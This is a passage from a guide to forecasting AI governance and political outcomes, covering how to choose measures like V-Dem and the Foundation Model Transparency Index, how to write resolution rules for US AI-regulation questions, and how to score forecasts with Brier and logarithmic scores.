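Experts estimated about a 25% chance that there would be four or more authoritarian states by 2040, and only if AI progresses rapidly. Four states already count as authoritarian under V-Dem's broader category and the second ranking.

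### Is democracy declining at all?

Expert-coded indices such as V-Dem's suggest that democracy has declined since about 2010, while more objective data mostly don't, and political scientists disagree about why. In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, Little and Meng gathered indicators that require little judgement. They reasoned that if leaders around the world were dismantling democracy, ruling parties should be losing fewer elections, but ruling parties have lost at a fairly constant rate since the late 1990s. Between 2000 and 2018, leaders reached the end of their final permitted term 234 times. They made a serious attempt to stay on in 60 of those cases and succeeded in 34, with no clear trend over the period. The evidence on the press was mixed, since the number of journalists in jail rose while the number murdered fell.

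Little and Meng consider two explanations for the gap. Leaders may have switched to subtler methods that factual indicators don't capture, or the experts may have become harsher judges, perhaps because they read so much about democratic decline. V-Dem usually has five to ten experts answer each question, and their answers typically differ from the average by a fifth to a quarter of the scale. Its statistical model adjusts for an expert who is always stricter than the others, but it probably wouldn't detect the change if they all became stricter together.

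Knutsen and colleagues, who work on V-Dem, reply that elections are a poor measure of democratic decline. Leaders who want more power now tend to weaken the media, the courts and civic groups, and in V-Dem's data the indicators for freedom of expression have fallen far more often than those for elections. They also argue that if experts had become more pessimistic in general, scores would have fallen nearly everywhere, but between 2012 and 2022, 32 countries clearly declined, 11 clearly improved and more than 100 showed no significant change. Fewer than 1.4% of the experts changed their earlier scores, and those who did were not consistently more pessimistic. This last point is weak evidence, because experts can judge recent years more strictly without changing their earlier scores. Freedom House, which publishes another expert-based index, also attributes the gap to the range of indicators,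 in *Difficult to Count, Important to Measure*.

V-Dem's researchers later ran an experiment to test their own coders for pessimism. In *Global Trends and Expert Perceptions*, Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues (2025) surveyed 334 coders, about a fifth of that year's total. They asked half of them about democracy worldwide first and their own country second, and reversed the order for the other half. On a scale from 0 (democracy in the coder's country has declined substantially) to 1 (it has improved substantially), coders asked about the world first averaged 0.31 and the others 0.35. The difference was not statistically significant, though the data are compatible with a drop of up to 0.11. Being asked about the world first did make coders significantly more pessimistic about the quality of their country's restaurants.

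The experiment offers some reassurance, but 88% of the coders already believed that democracy was declining worldwide, so one more question about it can't have changed their outlook much. If years of bad news had made the coders stricter, both halves of the sample would have become stricter equally, and comparing them would not reveal it.

In *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding*, Little and Meng point out that none of their critics disputes the stability of electoral competition. They ask why, if leaders have weakened people's rights, those leaders aren't staying in power longer. They also acknowledge that the trends differ only modestly and that both explanations may be partly right. *Measuring Backsliding with Observables*, which tries to reconstruct democracy scores from observable facts, finds no change or at most a modest decline.

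V-Dem's latest figures can support either view, depending on how they are aggregated. Nord and colleagues count 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025, with 74% of the world's people living in autocracies. India alone has nearly 18% of the world's population, so classing it as a democracy, as EIU does, would lower that share to about 56%. If every country counts equally, the average score on the Liberal Democracy Index fell only from 0.374 in 2024 to 0.372 in 2025, and 175 of 179 countries did not change significantly. The United States fell from 0.75 to 0.57, the largest annual drop in its history. The figures for the average country come from a commentary in the same report by four of V-Dem's five principal investigators, who stand behind the data but consider some of the report's conclusions overstated.

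V-Dem's data show that democracy declined in 2025 if countries are weighted by population, but the result is too close to call if they are weighted equally, and EIU's index shows no decline. Forecasters should choose the measure that best fits the theory they are testing. Under the disempowerment theory in the previous section, citizens can lose influence while elections continue, so how often ruling parties lose elections is a poor test. Expert ratings of civil liberties fit the theory better, but coders who worry about AI may mark countries down because of that worry. Forecasters should therefore predict both the ratings and something factual, such as the number of journalists in jail.

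### When the measure itself changes

A forecast for 2035 also depends on somebody still publishing the measure in the same form. V-Dem's researchers recalculate their whole dataset every year, including scores for past years, so India's score for 2025 may be different in the 2031 edition. A forecast of a fall between two years should therefore use scores from the same edition. V-Dem's experts also rate most aspects of election quality only in years when a country votes, so the American score for clean elections could hardly change in 2025, and any deterioration since 2024 will show up all at once in the data for 2026.

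Measures of AI companies are newer and change faster. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2023) introduced a score out of 100 for how much developers disclose about their large general-purpose models, including the data and computing power used to build them and how people use them. The researchers searched for public information on ten developers, who averaged 37. For the second edition, in 2024, they kept the same 100 indicators but asked developers to submit reports, which could include previously unpublished information. Fourteen developers averaged 58. For the 2025 edition, the researchers revised the indicators, adding some on how companies acquire data and monitor use, and scored companies such as DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. The average fell to about 40.

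Someone who predicted in 2024 that transparency would keep improving would have been wrong by 18 points or more. But we can't tell from the two averages how much of the fall came from companies becoming more secretive and how much from different questions and different companies. The rise from 37 to 58 is also hard to interpret, because the method of collecting information had changed. A forecaster can avoid the problem by keeping a copy of the 2024 indicators and predicting how the same companies will score on them. Somebody then has to redo the scoring by hand, which is a lot of work for 100 indicators but manageable for ten.

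### Scoring companies on their promises

The White House obtained voluntary commitments from seven leading AI companies in July 2023, and nine more had joined by the following summer. The companies promised, among other things, to test models before release and to protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues turned the eight commitments into a detailed rubric and scored all 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed.

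OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. Companies did worst on the security of model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. A zero means the researchers found no public evidence that counted. A company may guard its weights well and say little about how, since a detailed description could help an attacker. The scores are therefore a reasonable measure of whether companies account for their promises in public, as Wang, Huang and colleagues want them to. They are a much weaker measure of whether companies keep those promises.

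The forecast "The average score for weight security will exceed 50% by 2028" could come true simply because companies published documents about precautions they had taken years earlier. A forecast about security itself would need something like the results of independent break-in tests, which companies seldom publish.

### When a measure becomes a target

Once people have a reason to care about a measure, some will find ways to change its value without changing what it measures. Knutsen and colleagues describe a test for election fraud that looks for unnatural patterns in the digits of official results, because officials who invent numbers tend to favour certain digits. Once researchers discuss the test in public, a careful official can randomise the digits. The test then misses more fraud, and elections would appear to be getting cleaner to a forecaster who relied on it.

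The same problem came up in a debate about limiting AI. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing that they have adequate safeguards. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (The Next Web, 2026) reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested perplexity as the measure.

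Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and, before each word or piece of a word, assigns probabilities to what might come next. If p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities it gave to the n pieces that actually came, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

Lower perplexity is better. A model that gives every correct piece of text a probability of 1/20 has a perplexity of 20, and one that gives each a probability of 1/10 has a perplexity of 10. Coders should rarely disagree about the result, because running the same model on the same text should give almost the same number.

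Validity is harder to establish. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, publishing the company's own figures and offering to collaborate. He argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, that it is easy to game, and that a limit based on it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for good results. A company close to the limit could stop improving its model's predictions of text and instead reward the model for completing difficult tasks. The model could then become much more capable while its perplexity stayed the same.

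Suppose someone forecasts that before 2030 no company will pass an agreed perplexity limit without showing adequate safeguards. The forecast could come true even if companies build the systems the limit was meant to hold back. A better forecast would add a second measure that companies have less reason to manipulate, such as the length of the tasks a model can complete in tests its developer has never seen.

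### A checklist for picking a measure

- Write down what the forecast is about, then list what could move the measure without changing that. If the list includes something likely, look for another measure.
- Try the measure on a few cases with well-known answers. If North Korea comes out as a democracy, the measure is wrong.
- Where coding needs judgement, have two people code the same sample and report their agreement corrected for chance.
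- Name the publisher, the edition, the list of countries or companies and the weighting. Keep a copy of the questions in case the publisher changes them.
- Work out how many changed answers lie between today's score and the threshold. If one or two would be enough, forecast the score instead of the category.
- Ask who would gain from moving the measure, and how cheaply they could do it.
- Choose a second measure of a different kind, and state in advance what it will mean if the two disagree.

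## Writing the rule that decides the outcome

A forecaster who has chosen a measure still has to write down which observations will make the forecast right. People who expect that "the US will regulate AI for safety" may be thinking of a statute, a presidential order, or one official stopping one product. In 2025 and 2026, four groups of question writers wrote resolution rules for this claim or a similar one. The forecasts they collected ranged from 1% to 50%, and much of that range comes from differences in wording and deadlines.

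### Four rules for one claim

The RAND Forecasting Initiative, the forecasting platform of the think tank RAND, used the narrowest deadline. Its question, *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation that substantively regulates*, covered laws enacted before 1 January 2026. To count, a law had to mention AI explicitly, go beyond general technology regulation and create binding requirements, such as mandatory safety standards, prohibited uses, or a compliance system with enforcement powers. Executive orders did not count, nor did laws that only funded research, set up study committees or defined AI. The forecasters' final combined probability was 1%, and the question resolved No.

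Metaculus' *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order* covers 2026 and accepts either a statute or a presidential order. Manifold's *[ACX 2026] Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute*, a copy of the question on a play-money betting site, reproduces the main conditions. The law or order must impose at least one new safety requirement, such as a risk assessment, incident reporting or a limit on access, on a private company that develops or deploys AI. The requirement must apply because of a model's general capability level or its classification as general-purpose, not because of a specific application, audience or type of content. The forecast of 820 Metaculus users stood at 21% on or after 25 June 2026.

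On Polymarket, where people bet real money, only a statute signed by the end of 2026 will do. ClearMarket's *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety bill before 2027?* reprints the rule, which lists four provisions and requires any one of them:

- a ban on creating or releasing specific AI systems
- limits on how developers may train AI systems
- a ban on using AI systems in certain applications, such as interacting with customers
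- a requirement that AI systems include some mechanism for human oversight

The price implied a 30% chance on 18 May 2026, according to Orrery's *U.S. enacts AI safety bill before 2027?*, and 9% on 3 June. Total trading in the market grew by only about $1,200 between the two dates, from $98,200 to $99,400, so the drop may not have been a response to important news. Orrery, which tracks such markets, had warned in May that small orders could move the price.

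LEAP, the repeated survey of experts and superforecasters, asked when the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert gave this a 25% chance by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034. Those who expected an early restriction pointed to new powers under the EU's AI Act that would take effect in August 2026. Those who expected a later one argued that companies' own restraint makes state action less necessary, and that governments usually regulate how people use a product rather than whether a company may publish it.

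LEAP's 50% covers three governments and several years, so it is not clearly more bullish than Metaculus's 21%. The meaning of "by 2028" also matters. A 25% chance spread evenly over the period after the survey is about 11% a year if the period runs to the end of 2028, two and a half years later, but about 17% a year if it ends at the start of 2028. A question writer can prevent this confusion by giving a full date.

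### The same events under each rule

The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, is one of several events that might have counted as the US regulating AI for safety. It makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI, and requires websites to remove them. The Act is binding and mentions AI, but the RAND team explained in the background to its question that the Act deals with publishing AI-generated content and does not directly regulate AI systems or their development. Polymarket's 2025 question had the same four provisions as its 2026 version, and Orrery's *U.S. enacts AI safety bill in 2025?* records that it resolved No, so the Act evidently did not count there either.

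On 2 June 2026 the president signed Executive Order 14409. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), tells agencies to design a voluntary framework for the most capable models. Under the framework, developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order also says that nothing in the section on the framework authorises a mandatory licence or clearance for new models. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026) later reported that the framework was complete.

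Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter that required a licence before any foreign national could use its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including people living in the United States and Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) announced that the company had to disable both models for all customers to comply. Kahn's *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026), published in Fortune, reported that officials had learned of a way around the safeguards meant to block Fable 5's advanced hacking abilities. Anthropic considered the weakness narrow and objected that the government should block unsafe models only through a clear process set out in a statute.

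On 26 June the department exempted certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, and on 30 June it ended the letter's controls on both models, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Directive to suspend access to Anthropic models Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

In another case, described in the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a second developer announced on 26 June that, at the government's request, it was releasing its new models first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. The developer was apparently OpenAI, since Metaculus lists a news report from the previous day that the administration had asked OpenAI to stagger a release.

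The table shows which of these events would satisfy each rule, regardless of the questions' dates. It also includes an imaginary federal statute that bans companies from offering AI chatbots to minors.

| Event | RAND | Metaculus | Polymarket | LEAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAKE IT DOWN Act, 2025 | No: regulates published content | No: applies to a type of content | No | No: does not restrict a model's release |
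| Executive order, 2 June 2026 | No: not a statute | No: voluntary | No: not a statute | No: voluntary |
| Directive to Anthropic, 12 June 2026 | No: not a statute | No: neither a statute nor an executive order | No: not a statute | No: Anthropic had already released the models |
| Staged release at the government's request, 26 June 2026 | No: not a statute | No: a request | No: not a statute | Unclear: a request that delayed public release |
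| Imaginary ban on chatbots for minors | Yes: prohibits a use of AI | No: applies to an audience | Probably Yes: bans AI from an application | No, unless it stops a new system's release |

None of the real events clearly counts under any of the four rules. The most striking omission is the directive, which temporarily cut off all users from two of the world's most capable models. A ban on chatbots for minors would probably satisfy two of the rules, even though it would leave those models on sale to adults.

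The rules aren't wrong, because the RAND team wanted to know about legislation, and an official's letter that lasted 18 days is not legislation. But anyone who reads "1%" or "9%" as the chance that the American government will interfere with AI models for safety reasons will be badly misled.

On 29 September 2026 the White House announced a further executive order and an agreement with industry, which may matter for the Metaculus question. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president presented them as a sign that the administration prefers working with AI companies to regulating them. This makes a new binding requirement unlikely. But the Metaculus rule depends on what an order requires, not on how officials describe it, so whoever resolves the question has to read the order itself.

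### How rules go wrong

A rule is ambiguous if one of its terms has two reasonable meanings in a case that might occur. Suppose the president made the June framework compulsory. The order defines "covered frontier models" by their advanced cyber capabilities, which the government measures with classified tests. It is unclear whether that would count as a requirement based on a model's *general* capability level, which Metaculus specifies. The exclusions don't apply, because skill at hacking is not an application, an audience or a type of content. But it isn't general capability either, though the models that are best at hacking tend to be the best overall. The rule's writer could settle this with one more sentence if they thought of the case in time.

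A rule is **underspecified** if it omits a possible case, even when its terms are clear. The title of the RAND question includes laws that "authorize regulation" of AI, but the detailed conditions require a law to create binding requirements. They do not directly cover a law that sets up a regulator and leaves it to write the requirements later, as American statutes often do. If Congress had passed such a law in December 2025, forecasters who relied on the title would have expected a Yes, while those who relied on the conditions could have argued for a No.

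**A law can meet a rule's wording but not its purpose.** Congress passes a large defence bill almost every year. If the next one forbids the armed forces to let an AI system launch nuclear weapons, it will arguably meet Polymarket's rule, because it bans AI from an application. Few people who bet on an "AI safety bill" have such a law in mind. The June directive shows the opposite error, because it was a safety restriction but nobody's wording covered it.

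A rule may allow a question to resolve Yes through an event the writer did not mean to ask about. This does little harm if the event is very unlikely, but it ruins the question if the event accounts for most of the probability of a Yes. Under the Metaculus rule, a president can bring about a Yes just by signing an order with one minor reporting duty for general-purpose models. A forecaster might give 20% almost entirely for that reason, and the forecast would then be a poor measure of whether the country is moving towards serious regulation. In May 2026 a trader on Manifold raised an estimate from 12% to 45%, largely because the White House was reportedly studying an order that would make companies prove new models safe before release. The June order was voluntary, which removed much of the reason for the increase. A writer who wants to know about Congress should ask only about statutes and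 put executive orders in a separate question.

**Badly set thresholds and deadlines.** By the end, the RAND question was too easy to be a useful test of forecasters, partly because a law that Congress has not begun to debate by December will not pass by New Year. LEAP did not have to guess a good deadline because it asked forecasters for the dates by which they thought the chance of an event would reach 25%, 50% and 75%. For a quantity, a writer can similarly ask for a range instead of choosing a cut-off.

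Bad incentives sometimes reward a forecaster for reporting something other than an honest probability. Suppose a market's price implies a 10% chance of an event in 2030, and a trader is sure the chance is 1%. A bet on No costs 90 cents and pays a dollar four years later, a gain of about 11%. Savings at 4% interest would earn 17% over the same period, so the trader will leave the price at 10% unless the site pays interest on bets. In a market as small as Polymarket's one on AI safety, a campaigner could also push the price up cheaply and then cite it as evidence that a law is coming. Questions about human extinction have the worst incentives, because nobody would be left to reward a forecaster who had predicted it.

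### Who decides the unclear cases

However careful the writer, events will eventually produce a case that the rule doesn't cover, and somebody will have to make a decision.

The question's author or the platform that published it usually decides how the question resolves. The RAND rule leaves unforeseen cases to its own team, which decides whether a law fits the "spirit" of substantive regulation. The team knows what it meant to ask and can decide quickly. But forecasters then have to predict the team's judgement as well as the actions of Congress, and an author who has also made a forecast has a conflict of interest. Manifold resolves its copy of a Metaculus question the same way Metaculus resolves the original, which keeps the two consistent but repeats any mistake.

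A more elaborate option is a resolution council, a panel that gives its best judgement when no other source can settle a question. *AI safety forecasting questions*, a list commissioned by the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, relies on such a council for subjects that are important and hard to measure. One question is how much the Chinese government will spend on training AI models between 2024 and 2040. China will probably not publish the figure, and the boundary between state and private spending is unclear, so the council is to make a good-faith estimate.

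A council lets forecasters ask questions they otherwise couldn't, such as whether a law has any real force. But the council must still exist when the answer is due, and by 2040 its members may have retired or lost interest. Forecasters may also try to predict the members' opinions instead of the facts. The same problem arises when other forecasters' answers settle a question. Choosing the members in advance, publishing how they have ruled on practice cases and requiring written reasons would help.

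Polymarket settles disputed outcomes by vote. An approved participant proposes an outcome, which stands if nobody challenges it. If challenges continue, holders of tokens from a separate system called UMA decide, and those with more tokens have more votes. Polymarket therefore does not have to judge its own markets. But a token holder may also have money on the outcome, and owning tokens does not require any knowledge of legislation.

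Even a very simple question can lead to a dispute. In 2025, Polymarket users could bet on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would wear a suit before July. On 24 June he went to a NATO summit in a dark jacket and matching trousers, which several news organisations called a suit. Others saw a military-style outfit. Traders had bet more than $200 million by the time the UMA voters settled the market as No in July. The decision infuriated those who had bet on Yes.

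The rule had left "suit" undefined and relied on "a consensus of credible reporting", but there was no consensus. Polymarket's rule for the AI safety bill names official government information as its source, but allows a consensus of credible reporting as an alternative. That alternative will hardly matter for deciding whether a bill became law, but it could matter a great deal for deciding whether a clause in a 2,000-page bill "requires human oversight", because journalists may describe the clause differently or not mention it.

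### Precise wording and the question people care about

The most precise question about legislation names a single bill, as in "Will this bill, with this number, become law by this date?" People would hardly ever disagree about the answer. But if Congress copies the whole text into another bill and passes that, the answer is No, even though everything the forecaster cared about has happened. At the other extreme, "Will the US regulate AI for safety, in the opinion of a council?" covers what forecasters care about but leaves them unsure what the council will count as regulation for safety.

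Some arithmetic helps in choosing between them. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance of serious regulation. The proposed rule would recognise it 80% of the time, and would give a mistaken Yes in 10% of the cases where nothing serious happens. The chance of a Yes is then

(0.20 × 0.80) + (0.80 × 0.10) = 0.16 + 0.08 = 0.24

The forecaster should answer 24%, which is close to 20%, but a third of the Yes outcomes (0.08 out of 0.24) would be mistaken. Someone who sees the question resolve Yes should therefore be only about 67% confident that serious regulation has arrived. Reducing the chance of a mistaken Yes when no serious law passes from 10% to 2% would raise that confidence to about 91%, even if the rule still missed a fifth of the serious laws. So when the event is unlikely, it is usually worth adding exclusions first.

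Each exclusion makes the rule longer, though, and people skip long rules. The Manifold trader who moved to 45% also cited a Senate committee's approval of the GUARD Act, a bill about safety disclosures and age checks for chatbots. Metaculus's conditions exclude requirements based on an audience or an application, so the bill would probably not have counted. The question's title did not mention this exclusion, and journalists and ministers often quote only the title. A title should therefore include the condition most likely to surprise people.

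It also helps to ask several narrow questions instead of one broad one. A set might cover a statute, an executive order, a government order to withdraw a model, and a council's opinion on whether any of them made a practical difference. The answers can then show that the government acted but that, in the council's opinion, little changed. The extra questions add little work because the same forecasters can answer all of them after reading the same background.

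### A question about the bills before Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI, and none was law. Transformer, an AI policy publication, compared them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, but they differ in ways that matter to a question writer. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Most of the SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft, would take effect only after 18 months.

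The question should describe what a law must do, because a question that named these proposals would be nearly worthless. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then expires. Supporters can reintroduce the same text in the next Congress, but it will have a new number and perhaps a new name. The power to block a model is a good criterion because all three proposals contain it and readers can check a law for it. If the criterion were "imposes safety standards", people could dispute whether the FRONTIER Act meets it.

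> Between 7 December 2026 and 31 January 2029, will the United States enact a law that gives the federal government a new power to keep general-purpose AI models off the American market for safety reasons?

The question resolves Yes if a single law meets all of these conditions:

1. The bill becomes a public law within the period, with the president's signature, without it or over a veto.
2. The law allows a federal agency, or a court at an agency's request, to forbid or delay a model's release to the American public, to make release depend on approval, or to order a company to withdraw a model it has already released.
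3. The power applies to models because of their abilities or the computing power used to train them, whatever customers use them for. A test of one dangerous ability, such as hacking, is enough.
4. Harm to public safety or national security is a ground for using the power. Privacy, copyright, bias and rules for government purchases are not enough on their own.

The source is the law's text and date on Congress.gov, the official website for federal legislation, or the Government Publishing Office's copy if the site is unavailable. News reports and politicians' descriptions don't count as sources. Executive orders, agency decisions under existing law, state laws and voluntary agreements don't count as the federal law.

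The deadline falls four weeks after the end of the next Congress, so that the president has time to sign a bill passed in its last days. The following decisions are part of the rule:

| Borderline case | Answer |
|---|---|
| Congress passes a law that lets an agency block models but sets no safety standards | Yes |
| The law passes in time, but the power starts 18 months later | Yes |
| The power is one clause in a defence or budget bill | Yes |
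| The agency must first persuade a court that a model is dangerous | Yes |
| A court suspends the law after its enactment | Yes |
| The law requires safety tests and fines companies that skip them, but nobody can stop a release | No |
| The law bans chatbots for minors | No |
| The law only prevents states from enforcing their own AI laws | No |
| The Commerce Department sends another letter like the one of 12 June 2026 | No |
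| Congress extends export controls to foreigners' remote use of AI models | No, unless the law also lets an agency keep a model from Americans |

Three of the No cases could easily arise. The GUARD Act resembles the chatbot ban. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) described a bipartisan draft from June that would create a federal framework for AI and temporarily set aside some state laws, and Congress might keep only the part that sets aside state laws. On export controls, Mayer Brown notes that a pending bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would let the Commerce Department regulate remote access to controlled technology. The department's June letter treated the department as already having this power, and an Anthropic customer has challenged that position in court.

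The organiser will name three people before the question opens, and they will decide by majority any case the table doesn't cover. At least one should be a lawyer who works on legislation, and none may forecast or bet on the question. They have 30 days to publish a decision with reasons. If the four conditions don't settle a case, they must ask whether the law gives the government a new power to keep an unsafe general-purpose model from the American public. A power is new if no statute clearly gave it to the government on 7 December 2026. This test lets them consider the question's purpose, as the RAND team could, but here the purpose is written down in advance.

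Before publishing the question, its author should give the rule to two people who have not seen the table of answers and ask them to judge the ten cases separately. If they disagree with each other or with the table, the conditions need revising. Twenty minutes of this testing will probably reveal more faults than another week of redrafting.

The question still has a large gap, because the government may go on restricting models without any new law. A second question can cover that: "In 2027 or 2028, will a company withhold or withdraw a general-purpose AI model from the American public for at least seven days, and state that a legally binding act of the federal government is the reason?" The June directive would have counted if this question had been open then. The letter mentioned only foreign nationals, but Anthropic disabled the models for everyone and named the directive as the cause.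 The staged release two weeks later would not have counted, because the company was responding to a request. If the second question resolves Yes and the first No, officials will have kept models from the public without a new power from Congress, as they did in June 2026.

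## Scoring forecasts and repeating the test

Once a question has resolved, anyone can use a scoring rule to grade the forecaster's probability against what happened, then average the scores over many questions. These averages are easy to misread. A forecaster can get an excellent score on AI legislation by saying that no bill will pass, and a worse forecaster will quite often beat a better one by luck unless there are hundreds of questions.

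### The Brier and logarithmic scores

The Brier score is (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The logarithmic score is −ln(q), where q is the probability given to what happened. Lower is better for both. Someone who answers 50% every time averages 0.25 on the Brier score and 0.69 on the logarithmic score.

The table scores a cautious and a bold forecaster on five invented questions about AI laws in 2027.

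| Question | Outcome | Cautious | Brier | Log | Bold | Brier | Log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will state A make companies report AI accidents? | Yes | 60% | 0.16 | 0.51 | 90% | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| Will country B license AI developers? | No | 30% | 0.09 | 0.36 | 5% | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| Will country C ban chatbots for minors? | No | 40% | 0.16 | 0.51 | 10% | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| Will country D repeal its AI law? | Yes | 30% | 0.49 | 1.20 | 2% | 0.96 | 3.91 |
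| Will country E set up an AI regulator? | No | 40% | 0.16 | 0.51 | 10% | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| **Average** | | | **0.21** | **0.62** | | **0.20** | **0.86** |

The bold forecaster wins narrowly on the Brier score but loses clearly on the logarithmic score, entirely because of the 2% for country D. The logarithmic score has no upper limit, whereas a single Brier score can't exceed 1. If the bold forecaster had said 0%, their average logarithmic score would be infinite and would stay infinite however good their later forecasts were. This heavy penalty suits forecasts of disasters, where the difference between 2% and 0.01% matters a great deal. For ordinary questions about legislation, the Brier score is easier to explain, and a single typing error has only a limited effect on a forecaster's average.

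Both scores are proper, which means that forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they really believe. If someone believes b and reports p, the Brier score they should expect is

b(1 − p)² + (1 − b)p² = b(1 − b) + (p − b)²

The reported probability affects only the last term, which is zero when p equals b. A forecaster who believes 70% and says 90% to sound decisive should expect a score of 0.25 instead of 0.21. The expected logarithmic score is also lowest when p equals b.

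A simpler rule, which scores a forecast by the gap between the probability and the outcome, is not proper. Someone who thinks an event is 70% likely would expect a gap of 0.42 from answering honestly and 0.30 from answering 100%, so the rule would push forecasters towards false certainty. A contest that pays only the winner creates a similar problem even with a proper score, because exaggerating a few forecasts improves the chance of coming first.

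### Calibration and discrimination

Suppose two forecasters assess the same 100 bills, 20 of which become law. The first gives every bill a 20% chance. These forecasts are perfectly calibrated but useless to a company that wants to know which laws to prepare for. The second gives 20 bills an 80% chance, and 12 of them pass. She gives the other 80 bills a 20% chance, and 8 of them pass. She is badly calibrated, since the bills passed 60% and 10% of the time, but she is much better at distinguishing the bills that pass from those that fail. This ability is called discrimination or refinement.

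The Brier score reflects both qualities:

Brier score = calibration error − refinement + uncertainty

Calibration error is the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and the frequencies with which the events happened. Refinement is the average squared gap between those frequencies and the overall frequency, here 20%. Uncertainty is f(1 − f), where f is the overall frequency, so it is the same for everyone who answers the same questions. The first forecaster scores 0 − 0 + 0.16 = 0.16, and the second scores 0.016 − 0.040 + 0.16 = 0.136.

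Poor calibration is also the easier fault to fix. A reader who uses the record to read the second forecaster's 80% as 60% and 20% as 10% can bring the score down to 0.12. No such correction would make the first forecaster's answers informative. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, the forecasting company FutureSearch split the scores of AI models in this way. GPT-5 Mini was slightly better calibrated than the larger GPT-5 (an error of 0.015 against 0.018) but had less refinement (0.067 against 0.076) and a worse Brier score.

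Good calibration on average can hide errors in particular fields. Blizovsky (2026), in the Hebrew article *A Study from Tel Aviv University*, reports that a team led by Michael Gilead analyzed 1,014,122 forecasts from Polymarket, Kalshi, Manifold and Metaculus. Overall, the probabilities closely matched the outcomes, but they were too high for military conflicts, international relations and technology, and too low for elections. Questions about AI treaties or export controls fall between several of these fields, so a platform's overall calibration is weak evidence of its calibration on those questions. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026), a study of Kalshi and Polymarket, also warns that pooling fields can hide large differences between them.

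Scoring questions before their deadlines can also bias the results. A question about whether a law will pass resolves as soon as the law passes, but stays open until the deadline if the law never passes. The questions resolved early therefore include too many laws that passed, which makes the forecasts look too low. *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (2025) measured this bias on 435,259 Metaculus forecasts about 2,018 events. Including just 35 events that had happened before their deadlines raised the frequency of "yes" outcomes by 1.47 percentage points at the same stated probabilities. Scorers can avoid the bias by leaving out every question whose deadline has not passed, even if its answer is already known.

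### What "nothing changes" scores

A baseline is a simple rule that a forecast has to beat to show skill. Most bills fail, so for legislation the natural baseline is to predict that nothing will change. If five out of 100 proposed AI laws pass, this baseline is right 95% of the time.

| Forecast | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| 50% for every bill | 0.250 |
| 0% for every bill ("nothing changes") | 0.050 |
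| 5% for every bill | 0.0475 |
| 30% for ten bills, three of which pass, and 2% for the rest | 0.041 |
| Perfect foresight | 0 |

Someone who knows nothing about AI policy except that laws seldom pass can score 0.0475. The forecaster in the fourth row has real insight, having put three of the five successful bills on a shortlist of ten, but gains less than 0.007. A skill score makes the comparison explicit:

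skill = 1 − (forecaster's score / baseline's score)

The shortlist's skill score is about 15%, where 0% means no better than the baseline and 100% means perfect foresight. A forecaster who advertises an average Brier score of 0.05 on AI legislation may be no better than the baseline.

Under the logarithmic score, the "nothing changes" baseline gets an infinite penalty as soon as one law passes, while the baseline that always forecasts 5% has an average penalty of about 0.20.

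Questions about bills that have already passed one chamber give forecasters more opportunity to show skill. News stories are a poor guide to which outcomes are uncertain. FutureSearch found that when a large institution had announced a plan, questions about whether it would be carried out within three months almost always resolved No.

### Social scientists against simple baselines

*Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (Forecasting Collaborative, 2023) tested whether experts could beat baselines of this kind. The project, led by the psychologist Igor Grossmann, gave teams of scientists 39 months of American data on 12 subjects, including political polarisation, support for the two main parties, life satisfaction and racial bias. In the first tournament, 86 teams predicted monthly values from May 2020 to April 2021. Six months into that period, 120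 teams, some of them new, received the latest data and forecast the remaining six months.

The organisers compared the teams with 802 members of the public and with three mechanical methods: the historical average, a random walk (which starts from the latest value and adds changes like those in the past) and a straight trend line. In the first tournament, the scientists significantly beat all three methods on only one of 12 subjects, explicit bias about gender and careers. In the second, they did so on five, all concerning racial or gender bias. Their later forecasts of polarisation had about twice the error of the trend line. Overall, the scientists were not significantly more accurate than the public.

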